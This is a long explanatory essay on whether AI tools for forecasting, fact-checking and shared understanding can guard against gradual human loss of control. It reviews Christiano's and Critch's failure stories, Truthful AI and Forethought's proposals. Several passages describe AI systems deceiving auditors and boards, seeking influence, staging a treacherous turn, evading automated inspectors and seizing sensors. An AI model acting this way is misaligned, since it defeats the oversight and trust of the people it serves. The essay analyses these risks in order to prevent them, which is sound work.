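# AI tools for collective understanding as a defence against gradual loss of human control

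## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Researchers and companies are building AI tools that help groups of people forecast events, check claims and work through disagreements. Some writers on AI risk count this as safety work. They fear that humanity may gradually lose control of its affairs as AI takes over more of the work of running economies and governments, and fewer people understand how they work. If people lose control partly because they understand too little, tools that improve understanding could help them keep it.

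Some years from now, AI systems might set most prices in a country, order most goods, decide most loans and write most contracts, too fast and in too much detail for anyone to follow. In this scenario, members of the national legislature's finance committee read a ten-page summary of the economy every Monday. One AI system writes the summary from data that other AI systems collected. In March the committee votes for a subsidy to lower food prices. In September its members read that food prices have fallen by 4 per cent.

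The legislature has kept all its formal powers. It can end the subsidy or double it, raise taxes, ban a product, dismiss a minister and pay for an inquiry. Its members can also see some things for themselves, since they buy food and voters write to them when the shops are empty. But they cannot check whether the 4 per cent means that the subsidy made food cheaper. It may have, but the sellers' pricing systems may instead have moved part of the cost into delivery charges, which the food index leaves out, or prices might have fallen without any subsidy. The members also cannot tell which facts are missing from the summary, or whether the subsidy law, which an AI system also drafted, sends the money to the firms they had in mind. An inquiry would have to examine millions of contracts, and the investigators would need AI to read them.

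Legislators have always worked from other people's summaries, but today a member who doubts a figure can question the official who produced it, and a rival economist can redo the calculation. In the imagined country, no person could explain the figure or check it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a possible future like this, in which people depend completely on AI agents as the experts in fields that people can no longer understand. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a related worry, that humanity could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any single AI seizing power. Its title has become a common name for this process.

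### The basic terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Writers disagree about what counts as slow, and AI Impacts, a research group, compares two definitions. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in recent decades, so even this slow takeoff would feel very fast to the people living through it. The argument for AI tools relies only on a looser sense of *slow takeoff*, in which AI grows from useful to far beyond human ability over years and people deploy it widely along the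 way. The legislature's country had a slow takeoff in this sense if its firms automated bookkeeping first, purchasing a few years later, and lending and contracts after that.

An AI system has *intent alignment* if it is trying to do what its operators want. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines this by the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. (Christiano used the fuller name, intent alignment, in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.) A system that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, because it thinks the person likes apples, is aligned but mistaken. So an aligned summary writer would not by itself solve the legislature's problem, because it could be trying to inform the members and still misjudge what they need to know.

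A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. The food index is the finance committee's proxy for affordable food. Reported crime is a proxy for crime, and the police can lower it by preventing crimes or by making them tedious to report. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells a story of gradual failure built on such gaps between proxies and goals. It contrasts persuading a person with helping that person work out what is true. A campaign can improve at persuasion by trial and error because it can count votes, but it has no similar count of how many voters came to understand the issues.

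*Collective epistemics* means the ways a society finds out what is true, shares it and comes to trust it. For a new medicine, a trial tests whether it works, journals and labels spread the result, and a regulator's approval gives doctors who haven't read the trial a reason to trust the result. *AI for epistemics*, sometimes called AI for human reasoning, means building AI systems and tools that help people reach accurate beliefs. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) divides this work into making AI better at finding things out and ensuring that people trust the results neither too little nor too much. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI and has produced much of the writing on this subject.

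*Differential acceleration* means speeding up helpful uses of AI relative to dangerous ones, rather than speeding up or slowing AI as a whole. For example, AI could help someone design a dangerous virus, while software that screens orders for synthetic DNA could stop them from buying the parts. If the screening would arrive three months after the design capability, six months of extra progress on screening puts it first. If it would arrive two years after, the same progress only shortens the period of exposure from twenty-four months to eighteen. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that even a small speed-up can matter a great deal if it changes which capability comes first. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also wants to speed up technologies that favour defence, but only in ways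 that do not give central authorities more power. A fact-checking system that only the government controlled would not meet this condition.

### The five premises

Writers who treat AI for epistemics as safety work tend to present their argument in pieces. The five premises below are a rough reconstruction of the whole argument.

1. People lose control gradually, and one reason is that they stop understanding the world they live in.
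2. People who understood their situation would act to keep control.
3. They would still have the power to do so.
4. AI tools can improve shared understanding of matters that are hard to check.
5. Work done now changes the outcome, and does not merely anticipate what companies will build anyway.

The case needs all five claims to hold, at least in part. If each had a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold would be about 33 per cent. A one-in-three chance of reducing a very large risk can still justify a good deal of inexpensive work. But strong evidence that AI can forecast well, for example, does not show that anyone would act on the forecasts.

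People's understanding may decay because the world becomes faster and more complicated than they can follow. It may also decay because they have less reason to keep it accurate. Finnveden observes, in Forethought's *Project ideas*, that until now people's influence has depended partly on having accurate beliefs. A shopkeeper who misjudges her customers, for example, can go out of business. Once people can leave every decision to AI, they lose less by being wrong, and their beliefs and habits of reasoning can deteriorate. People can also lose control for reasons other than misunderstanding. Workers replaced by machines lose bargaining power however well informed they are, and the more of the problem that comes from causes like this, the less tools for understanding can help.

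The expectation that people would act on better understanding draws on the idea of an *unforced error*, a disaster that the people in charge did not want and could have avoided had they understood their situation. Finnveden thinks that most of the risk of an AI takeover is of this kind, because the great majority of powerful people do not want one and many of them underestimate the danger. He writes that his estimate of the probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected them to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is one person's judgement, and it concerns takeover, which almost nobody wants. A gradual loss of control is a harder case, because many people gain something at each step. For example, a member of a legislature's finance committee may see that automated lending is reducing the legislature's influence, and still vote for more of it because her district's pension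 fund owns the lenders.

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios portray people as too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without reflecting on it or putting up real opposition, and he expects AI to provoke organised resistance and serious conflict. If he is right, people are readier to act than the argument implies, and less likely to lose control quietly because they don't understand what is happening. The tools would then matter less for rousing people, but they might still help people decide what to resist, since an angry public can ban the wrong thing.

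Whether AI can help with matters that are hard to check depends partly on feedback. Developers can score a forecast of tomorrow's headlines within a day, and train a system on very many such scores. For forecasts more than a year ahead, Finnveden expects that they will have no outcomes to train on and will have to rely on human feedback, even though human judgement is what the tool was meant to improve. He proposes using forecasts of one to twelve months to study which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth, in the hope that the lessons carry over to longer forecasts. The word "shared" in the premise also requires that people across political parties trust the tool. If only the governing party trusts a forecasting system, its forecasts become one more thing for the parties to argue about. Finnveden therefore wants institutions with different political affiliations to verify the methods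 separately.

All these tools may arrive anyway. Zershaaneh Qureshi names this as one of the pitfalls of working in the field when introducing an article on the subject by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains why extra work might make little difference. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, a charity that pays for a tool may only displace a company that would have built the same one, and a later generation of AI may make the work very easy to repeat. Extra work can still matter if it gives a head start at a crucial moment, or one that lasts because early progress feeds later progress. The best prospects are in areas where the market pays badly. Finnveden similarly advises against building what others will build better, and favours methods that gain from more computing power over ones that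 more computing power will replace. He also sees some room to speed up understanding separately from building new technology, because the two call for somewhat different methods. Builders usually get quicker feedback from experiments, while forecasters and policy analysts have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias.

Another argument rests on *path dependence*, in which early choices shape later ones so strongly that they are hard to undo. In a 2026 essay on how AI may change the way people work out what to believe, Forethought reasons that people with good information and tools can recognise better ones more easily than people with bad ones can, so small early differences can grow. This strengthens the case for starting early, but it also makes a bad start more harmful, because a poor tool that wins the public's trust first may be difficult to replace.

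### Understanding and power

Understanding a situation means knowing what is happening, why, and what would change it. Power is the ability to make that change. People can have understanding without power, as when a tenant understands every clause of a lease but still has to sign it.

Suppose an excellent tool shows the finance committee that automated lenders have stopped serving small towns, and every party accepts the finding. The legislature then passes a law requiring the lenders to serve those towns. The lenders may comply, or they may meet only the letter of the law by offering loans on terms that no one would take. Or the treasury may depend so heavily on revenue from the lenders that the government prefers not to enforce the law. In the last two cases, the committee members would know what had gone wrong, and a better summary would not help them fix it.

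Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt divide dealing with a danger into three steps: identifying the challenge and strategies that might meet it, coordinating on those strategies, and implementing them. Forecasting and fact-checking tools help with the first step. Forethought has other tools in mind for the second, such as automated negotiation and systems that verify treaty compliance. Implementation requires control over things such as money, law or machines, which information does not directly provide.

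Still, the two affect each other. A voter who believes she alone sees a problem has little reason to protest, but she has more if she learns that her neighbours see it too. Timing also matters. If the committee learns about the lenders while the country still has bank staff who can assess a loan, it can credibly threaten to take business away from the lenders. Twenty years later, the same knowledge would give it much less leverage. The premise that people would still have the power to act therefore depends partly on understanding improving before people become too dependent on AI.

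### If takeoff is fast

The argument weakens as takeoff gets faster. In the argument, AI comes between the legislature and its economy because firms and ministries have had years to deploy it. A takeoff of a few months would leave no time for that, and it would also give people little time to come to trust the tools. Checking a forecasting system's one-year forecasts takes at least a year, and parliaments need longer than that to change how they work. Forethought concedes that even the best AI tools may not let people keep up if technological progress becomes fast enough.

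Differential acceleration faces the same difficulty. Buterin found one criticism of his earlier writing the most compelling. People in AI safety told him that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so speeding up good technology would not be enough and governments must also slow down bad technology. Buterin responds by discussing legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If he were convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would favour maintaining the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

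A narrower version of the argument still holds in a fast takeoff. Finnveden most wants to inform the decisions of the leading AI companies and governments, and good advice at the right moment might still save them from an avoidable mistake. The tools would then serve a few dozen or a few hundred people, and the public and most legislatures would learn of the decisions afterwards.

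## The failure stories of 2019 to 2021

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* is the best-known early account of people gradually losing control to AI. He posted it on 17 March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk happens. Christiano thought an AI catastrophe would probably differ from the one most people imagined, in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. His account assumes that people have already deployed AI widely, and he wrote that the faster AI progressed, the more he expected failure to resemble the common picture.

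The essay describes the two problems that Christiano considered most important if people fail to solve intent alignment. He wrote in the comments that in his median outcome, people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. On AXRP in 2021, he guessed that the risk of failure makes the future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation. He put the loss close to 100 per cent if alignment went as wrong as it could.

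### Getting what can be measured

Part I of the essay opens by contrasting persuading a voter with helping him find out what is true. Christiano credits Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, with sharpening this example. A persuader can test messages, and can also build a model that predicts the voter's behaviour and search for actions that lead to the desired vote. A helper has to understand why a particular explanation would serve the voter well, and needs that understanding even to know what to learn from new data. Similarly, Christiano writes that it is easier to measure whether someone feels less uncertain than whether they know more, and easier to measure wealth on paper than real control over resources.

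People already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these goals and those that are hard to measure, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies. People also steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want, but over time this reasoning becomes weak compared with methods refined by trial and error.

The proxies then stop matching the goals they stand for. Companies pursuing profit serve their customers at first, but later mostly manipulate them and capture their regulators. Investors who want to do good with their money end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have. The police create a false sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Lawmaking aims to appear to solve problems, and eventually succeeds by weakening people's ability to notice problems and telling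 them convincing stories about where the world is going.

The imagined country's finance committee could not check its Monday summary because the economy had become too complicated. In Christiano's version, years of trial and error have also favoured summaries that keep the committee's members satisfied. A tool that explains complicated things clearly would help with the first problem, but it would help much less with the second unless its developers could train it on truth instead of satisfaction.

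For a while people can repair the proxies. If the police suppress complaints, for example, a government can survey victims directly. As the system grows, finding the faults and designing the repairs become too hard for human reasoning, so people leave that work to trial and error as well. The repair process then needs a measurable target, perhaps the number of faults that inspectors report, and so has the same problem as the proxies it was meant to repair. Eventually, any large reform meets resistance from millions of systems, each pursuing some simple target.

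There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people sense it, and populist movements demand reform, but their efforts mostly push in the wrong direction. Intellectual elites can't settle the question either, because people are getting richer for a time and the trend looks much like ordinary lobbying or corruption. Some states do slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily, even though their leaders understood enough to act. So misunderstanding is only one of the causes, even in this story, which suits the case for better public understanding unusually well.

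Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives more reasons why human understanding would fail. AI systems will have seen far more data about their own field than any person has, and they will be fast and very numerous. Today, someone who applies AI to a task often has to understand the task quite well, but nobody will need to once AI also does that work.

### The need for an epistemic advantage

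Part II of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and its argument about detecting them applies directly to tools for understanding. Developers keep the systems that do well in training, and a system that seeks influence will do well because good performance gains it more influence. Christiano argues that rooting out such systems requires an "epistemic advantage" over them, meaning that people must be better at working out what the systems are doing than the systems are at hiding it. People lose that advantage once the systems can outthink them. They then have to use automated inspectors, which come from the same kind of training and may seek influence too.

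A public fact-checking system that checks other AI systems' claims would be in the same position as the inspectors. Its accuracy on ordinary questions whose answers people can look up would not show that it was reliable on the questions where people needed it most.

### Two stories from 2021

Christiano added detail in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, posted on 7 April 2021. "Outer" here means that the fault lies in the goal set by training, which the AI systems faithfully pursue. They try to make things look good to the people who judge them. He said that, compared with his expectations, alignment in the story is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is still worse.

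AI systems first take over factories, shipping and construction, and people can follow what is happening. Soon nobody can say why one factory design is better than another, so people judge by results. Shareholders get their money, and cities survive in simulated wars. But a financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city on condition that the messages from it look fine. People respond sensibly. They penalise advisers for fraud discovered later, correct the audits and check the messages against satellite pictures. Then they audit the auditors and install hundreds more cameras.

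In the story, human understanding fails in two stages. At first people do not understand the economy, but they still understand the alarms meant to warn them about it. They could shut the new factories down while experts investigated, but good forecasts from AI systems show that any country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant. Later, machines have also designed and built the sensors, the communications and the accounting, and people cannot tell whether all is well when the alarms are silent.

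This society has many tools for understanding. Powerful AI tutors explain the world to people, who are better educated than ever, but the automated economy changes much faster than they can learn. AI watchdogs explain why particular developments are dangerous, and for a time their warnings lead to real reforms. Eventually people cannot tell which alarming stories are true. Some AI auditors find nothing wrong, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in a way people would understand. In the end the machines seize the sensors and data centres, and the reports go on showing good news when people are already dead or powerless.

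The tutors and watchdogs are fictional, so their failure is not evidence about real tools, but it does illustrate the difficulty real tools would face. Making people wiser than they are today would not be enough if the world became harder to understand at a faster rate. Christiano guessed that the shift from a slightly strange world to extremely rapid change would take between 3 and 30 years. He set the story near the short end, and thought it would be much less frightening at the long end, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

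Andrew Critch, who has worked as an algorithmic stock trader and a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had posted a similar set of stories a week earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors. In the main story, companies buy software that does the work of managers, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

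Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. It ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it reaches the same result no matter who carries out the steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins. In the production web, competition keeps pushing the process toward its result, so correcting one company or one AI system changes little.

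In Critch's story, people lose their understanding of what the companies are doing and regain it too late to stop them. The companies trade in purely digital currencies, so regulators have no paper trail to audit. Even the companies' own directors cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts cannot help, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and goods are very cheap. Then people realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. The machines gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

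In the version with automated banks, having more information does not save people. Governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Unlike the public in Christiano's story, the public in Critch's does reach agreement, but too late to act on it. A tool could change this ending only by helping people agree earlier, while there were still few enough companies to stop.

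Critch also wrote a faster version, in which trading software takes over much of the economy within about a year. Some of these programs run anonymous news sites. They leak information about companies that is true but selected to make those companies more willing to do business with the programs. Later, almost everyone is reading articles that the programs have selected to make the new economy look good.

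### What readers disputed

Tobias Baumann, a researcher who studies risks of future suffering, doubted that AI would make these problems worse. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he pointed out that human organisations already chase what is easy to measure and that people usually keep the harm within bounds. He added that a generally intelligent AI should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that machine learning largely means trying things and doing more of what works. He agreed that AI need not always work this way, and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. Christiano's first step is therefore a claim about training methods, and better methods could make it false.

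Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, thought the essay made the danger sound too mild. It had led a Vox journalist to describe humans becoming irrelevant, although the story ended with AI systems controlling military force. Christiano agreed that he had understated the end state, and that the slow decline of Part I might look brief to an outsider, with an AI takeover following perhaps a year or so after things went wrong. He had focused on that period because it was the last in which people could have done something. In a later comment, quoted by a reader in the same thread, he described the catastrophic form of Part I as a kind of power-seeking by misaligned AI, which he thought was the main way the damage would become permanent. Writers who cite the essay as an account of losing control without an AI takeover therefore leave out part of Christiano's view.

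Shulman doubted that the intermediate period would last. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media feeds that manipulate users for clicks, while people without it would lose nearly everything. If he was right, tools for public understanding would be easy to build if people had such AI, but would have little time to work if they didn't. The commenter SoerenMind replied that somewhat aligned AI might get the alignment work wrong, so the plan needed solutions that people could check.

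Wei Dai thought no single story could cover most of the risk. He added other dangers, including AI-powered propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane. Christiano classed this as a separate problem from intent alignment, though he said aligned AI might help solve it. Dai replied that it looked like an extreme case of getting what you can measure. Dai's reading fits Christiano's essay better, since persuasion is the essay's leading example of a measurable goal.

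They took the question up again under Christiano's 2021 story, where Dai asked what would protect people from AI persuasion. Christiano imagined automated systems that would screen each message and either tell the recipient what it was meant to achieve or block it. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one, so a defender with equally good AI could keep up. Dai asked how the filter would distinguish an honest conversation about ethics from one that an AI had optimised to convert the listener. Nobody knows how to reliably identify sound reasoning in philosophy, so the filter might miss the same errors as the listener. Christiano hoped that people could postpone most of their moral deliberation until the dangerous period was over. He thought protection from manipulation was possible in principle, much as computer security is, but that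 civilisation might not achieve it.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned the ending of Part II, in which influence-seeking systems turn on people during a crisis. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He compared the scenario to all the world's leaders launching coups at the same moment, which is possible but not likely. Dai replied with the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination. Ngo later reread the essay, found it too vague about what the systems would do, and lowered his confidence in the scenario.

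In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether honest advice from AI would be enough to keep companies from ruining their shareholders. Christiano could not see how this would happen if each company's AI was aligned with its shareholders, because an aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. Critch answered that the board would already have told its AI to stop holding such meetings because they slowed the company down. Every board would want the other companies to slow down too, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement. Christiano considered an AI that keeps the directors content while drifting away from what they want to be a standard case of misalignment.

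Shulman thought that reasonably aligned AI would remove most of the risk. He expected honest AI advisers to tell the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die, and thought those leaders were few enough to reach a deal and strong enough to make everyone else slow down. Critch was less confident that the warning would come in a form that made anyone act. He imagined a business culture that gives up human control in steps too small to make the leaders negotiate. He put at least a 10 per cent chance on two or more cultures racing in this way until humanity dies out this century, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power. Both views were judgements that neither man had a way to test.

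### The remedies they proposed

Christiano's remedy was research on intent alignment. Critch wanted to reduce competitive pressure and help companies and states cooperate. He urged researchers to study groups of interacting AI systems, and in the comments he added fairness, transparency and methods for combining many people's preferences. In 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment* emphasised competition, as Critch had. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought that solving either alignment or coordination would make both 2021 stories implausible. He leaned towards alignment as the better use of additional technical work.

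Several people in these essays and threads came close to proposing public reasoning tools as a safety programme, but nobody did so until the following years. In 2019 Shah commented that Part I seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as weak as it was then. He somewhat expected people to solve the problem by default, by using more capable AI to improve their reasoning, and he noted that Christiano had been promoting this approach. But this was a forecast, and if it was correct, there was little need for a special effort. Christiano's message filter would have protected its user without giving the public a shared view of anything. Another reader of his 2021 story suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international halt until people understood the technology better. Christiano thought this feasible and perhaps the easiest way to avoid that particular failure, but it was not his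 main focus.

He came closest to endorsing better public understanding in his debate with Critch. He wrote that improvements that help people confront problems also tend to bring future problems sooner, because human activity causes most of them. He thought more accurate beliefs, among both people and institutions, offered a better trade-off than better cooperation, which in turn offered a better one than bigger brains. He thought such general improvements were usually less cost-effective for alignment than direct work on it, but they also helped with many other problems. Critch agreed with the ranking but noted that some beliefs are self-fulfilling, as when two rivals each learn that the other expects to be cheated, and both decide to cheat first. He suspected that improvements in accuracy that push people toward such outcomes could be worse than no improvement.

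## The case for better collective judgement, 2021 to 2025

In October 2021, six months after Christiano's second failure story, Owain Evans and seven colleagues proposed a rule for what AI systems may say. Their paper, *Truthful AI*, came from OpenAI and two research institutes at Oxford. Two of the colleagues, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt, later made the case at Forethought for AI tools.

### A rule against careless falsehoods

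Laws against fraud, perjury and defamation already punish some human lies, but they often depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is a hard test to apply to AI. Suppose a travel company trains a chatbot to sell tickets, and the chatbot learns to tell customers that only two seats are left, because customers then buy. Nobody told it to say this, and it is unclear whether it believes anything about the seats. Evans and colleagues would call the statement a kind of lie because the training selected for a falsehood, but an outsider would have to examine the training to prove that.

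They therefore proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Someone assessing the travel chatbot would only need to find out how many seats were left and whether the chatbot could have looked it up. The standard covers the truthfulness of what a system says, not its honesty, meaning whether it says what it believes. A company could satisfy a rule about honesty by training its system to believe that the company's products are safe. The truthfulness standard would also become stricter over time, because a mistake that no system could catch in 2021 becomes negligent once ordinary systems can catch it.

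Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on complaints about it afterwards. Industry could set up these bodies itself, or the law could require them. Evans and colleagues expected that market pressure alone would not make systems truthful enough. Customers quickly notice a wrong train time, but they may never find out that an answer about a politician's record was false, so they cannot reward the company whose system got it right.

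*Truthful AI* also warns that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. Standards could also become too rigid, so that a system would violate them by stating something true before experts accepted it. In a discussion of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, one reader feared that rival evaluators would split the internet into separate censorship regimes. Someone suggested in reply that the standards could be voluntary and people could choose among competing evaluators. That would avoid imposed censorship, but each party could choose an evaluator that agreed with it, leaving people no closer to a shared view of the facts.

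The rule would give the imagined finance committee only part of what it needs. The statement that food prices had fallen by 4 per cent may have been correct, in which case a certifier would have passed it even if it misled members into thinking the subsidy had worked. The trading programs in Critch's faster story also leaked only true information. The AI system would have to answer truthfully if a committee member asked whether delivery charges had risen, but she would first have to think of the question.

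Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, worried in *Risks from AI persuasion* that people might build AI that is good at changing minds well before they build AI that explains things correctly. Like Christiano, she thought success at persuasion was easier to measure than success at explaining things correctly.

Most of the benefits that *Truthful AI* describes are to public debate and the economy. An appendix connects its standard of truthfulness to misaligned AI and to the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. A system that reliably told the truth could not hide such a plan from people who asked about it. A forum post introducing *Truthful AI* gave two further reasons for people concerned with the long-term future to care about truthfulness. The time for setting standards for AI speech might be limited, and truthfulness was a more concrete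 target than "avoiding AI risk" but similar enough to be good practice for it.

### Disasters that nobody wants

Finnveden widened the subject in two long posts in 2024. In January he published a list of project ideas, and in August, in a post published by Forethought, he explained why the work mattered and which parts of it would last. His main reason is the danger of unforced errors, and he estimates in the August post that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the probability of an AI takeover.

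This estimate depends on what leaders would do once they knew how likely a takeover was. In a footnote, Finnveden considers leaders who understand the danger and race anyway, because beating a rival matters to them about as much as avoiding a takeover. He expects that a government that saw a significant risk would stop a race between its own companies. Races between countries are harder to stop, but he is fairly optimistic that they would end if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at 20 per cent or more. His argument is therefore strongest if the true risk is both large and widely understood. If the best estimate were 5 per cent, well-informed leaders might still decide to race.

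AI could have some advantages over the experts people already consult. Finnveden thinks that with progress on alignment, people could be more confident that an AI investigator was trying to report the truth than they usually can be about a human one. Societies can sometimes agree when the evidence is overwhelming, and AI could gather that much evidence on questions that are now too expensive to study so thoroughly. Researchers can also control what an AI system has seen. They could ask a system that has read nothing written after 2020 to predict the events of 2030, and then compare different ways of reasoning by how accurate their predictions were.

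Finnveden accepts that people who worry about misalignment should trust AI advice less, but he thinks the advice could still help them judge whether AI is dangerous. For example, developers might have aligned one generation of systems and be worried about the next. Or people might trust a system on questions where they can spot-check its reasoning, while still fearing a sudden treacherous turn. This only partly answers Christiano's point about epistemic advantage, since the influence-seeking systems he describes would also do well on anything people could check.

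Another objection is that people could leave these problems to more capable future AI. Finnveden replies that AI able to analyse a danger may arrive after AI able to create it. Current training methods work best where feedback is plentiful, and he suspects that inventing a frightening technology provides better feedback than working out a policy for handling it. For example, an engineer may learn within days that a design has failed, but the flaws in a treaty can go unnoticed for years.

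### How early choices could last

Finnveden considers his arguments for path dependence less solid than his arguments that the subject is important. The path dependence arguments start from the observation that people today believe many things the available evidence doesn't support, because politics and self-interest distort their beliefs. More capable AI would not remove those pressures, so he does not expect good technology to lead automatically to good judgement.

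Finnveden then describes a feedback loop in which poor methods of judging make it harder to find better ones. He thinks people often accept the truth when it is presented clearly enough, but ambiguity lets them keep believing what they prefer. If two advisory services have public records going back years, members of the finance committee can see which has made fewer mistakes, and it would be embarrassing to choose the other. Without such records, each party can pick the service it likes.

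Another argument concerns a *veil of ignorance*, where people agree on a procedure before they know whom it will favour. Nobody yet knows what AI-based methods will conclude about many political controversies. People who believe they are right expect a good method to agree with them, so they may support it now and oppose it after it has contradicted them. This argument is weaker if the new method resembles one they already distrust.

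The closest thing to evidence for this is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which the US Congress set up in the 1970s so that it could rely less on the president's budget office. In the January post, Finnveden proposes a similar non-partisan agency that would use AI to advise on policy. He judges the CBO fairly successful, citing a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that it had issued credible forecasts about both parties' bills, and none disagreed. The example shows that politicians can keep using an agency whose findings sometimes go against them. But the survey respondents were economists, while the proposed agency would need politicians and voters to keep accepting its conclusions.

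Early investment could also matter. Finnveden can imagine AI companies continually improving their systems' forecasting and strategic advice, and sharing these abilities with other institutions. He can also imagine them using AI almost entirely for technical research. He admits that both futures may seem plausible to him only because of his own ignorance. Even in the second, he expects that very capable AI will eventually be easy to use for advice, so the harm would come from a delay of perhaps a few critical years. He also wants companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

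Some choices might never be corrected. People are likely to use AI assistants to filter what they read, partly as protection against manipulation. Some may ask their assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and certain communities may pressure their members to do so. If one of those views is correct, these people may never hear a good argument for it. Institutions also need time to build a reputation, so an early one could gain a semi-permanent advantage over its competitors, whether or not it deserves it.

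### What kind of ability to improve

Finnveden wants AI at any given level of general ability to be relatively better at helping people understand things, rather than more capable across the board. He explains this with three contrasts.

One distinction is between persuading people of true things and persuading them of anything. In a 2024 evaluation of Google DeepMind's models, which included a test called "web of lies", the models were significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones in that test. Finnveden wondered whether this was only because developers had trained the models to be honest. He asked Rohin Shah, who said that, as far as he knew, the researchers had had no trouble getting the models to lie. The result is encouraging for the models of that time, but it is little evidence about a system trained specifically to persuade.

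Another distinction is between understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy analysis, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and building new technology, which includes coding, AI research, biology and robotics. Finnveden suspects, but is not confident, that speeding up understanding relative to building is good, because he fears that new technology will cause accidents or help people make biological weapons. The two can't be fully separated, since better ways of getting useful work out of AI models can also speed up AI research. Finnveden therefore recommends focusing on neglected abilities such as forecasting and avoiding commercially attractive ones such as coding.

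The remaining contrast is about who can use what an AI system knows. Suppose a developer trains a system to predict share prices. The system might form sophisticated ideas about how companies and governments behave, while the developer sees only a list of prices. If the system can use more of its knowledge for its own goals than its developers can use for theirs, a takeover becomes more likely, because the system could act on abilities they didn't know it had. Even without a takeover, people could direct the system's full ability only toward goals they can measure. Here Finnveden describes the same gap between proxies and goals that Christiano's 2019 essay opens with.

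Finnveden names several lines of alignment research that could help with all three contrasts. In *scalable oversight*, people use AI to help check the work of other AI. For example, an answer might come with a long argument broken into small steps, so that a person could spot-check some. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and studying when it learns to outperform the supervisor. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means drawing out a model's knowledge even on questions where nobody can reward it for a correct answer.

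Researchers could also experiment on persuasion directly. The August post includes a proposal by Tom Davidson to train AI systems to manipulate people, see which techniques they use, and learn to detect those techniques. Finnveden suggests a similar test for AI advisers. One team would make an adviser as subtly misleading as possible, and people would use it to answer questions whose answers become known within a year. If the users ended up with terrible answers and didn't notice, they should assume that a deceptive system could mislead them about longer-term questions too.

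Some of his ideas for independent evaluators go further than checking individual statements. Evaluators could publish how often an AI system gives different audiences contradictory answers, or whether it becomes more evasive on subjects where its developer has money at stake. They could also test people's knowledge of a topic before and after a conversation with the system. If people did worse afterwards, the system would be misleading them, even if each sentence was true. A test like this might catch the finance committee's summary, if somebody else knew the right answers.

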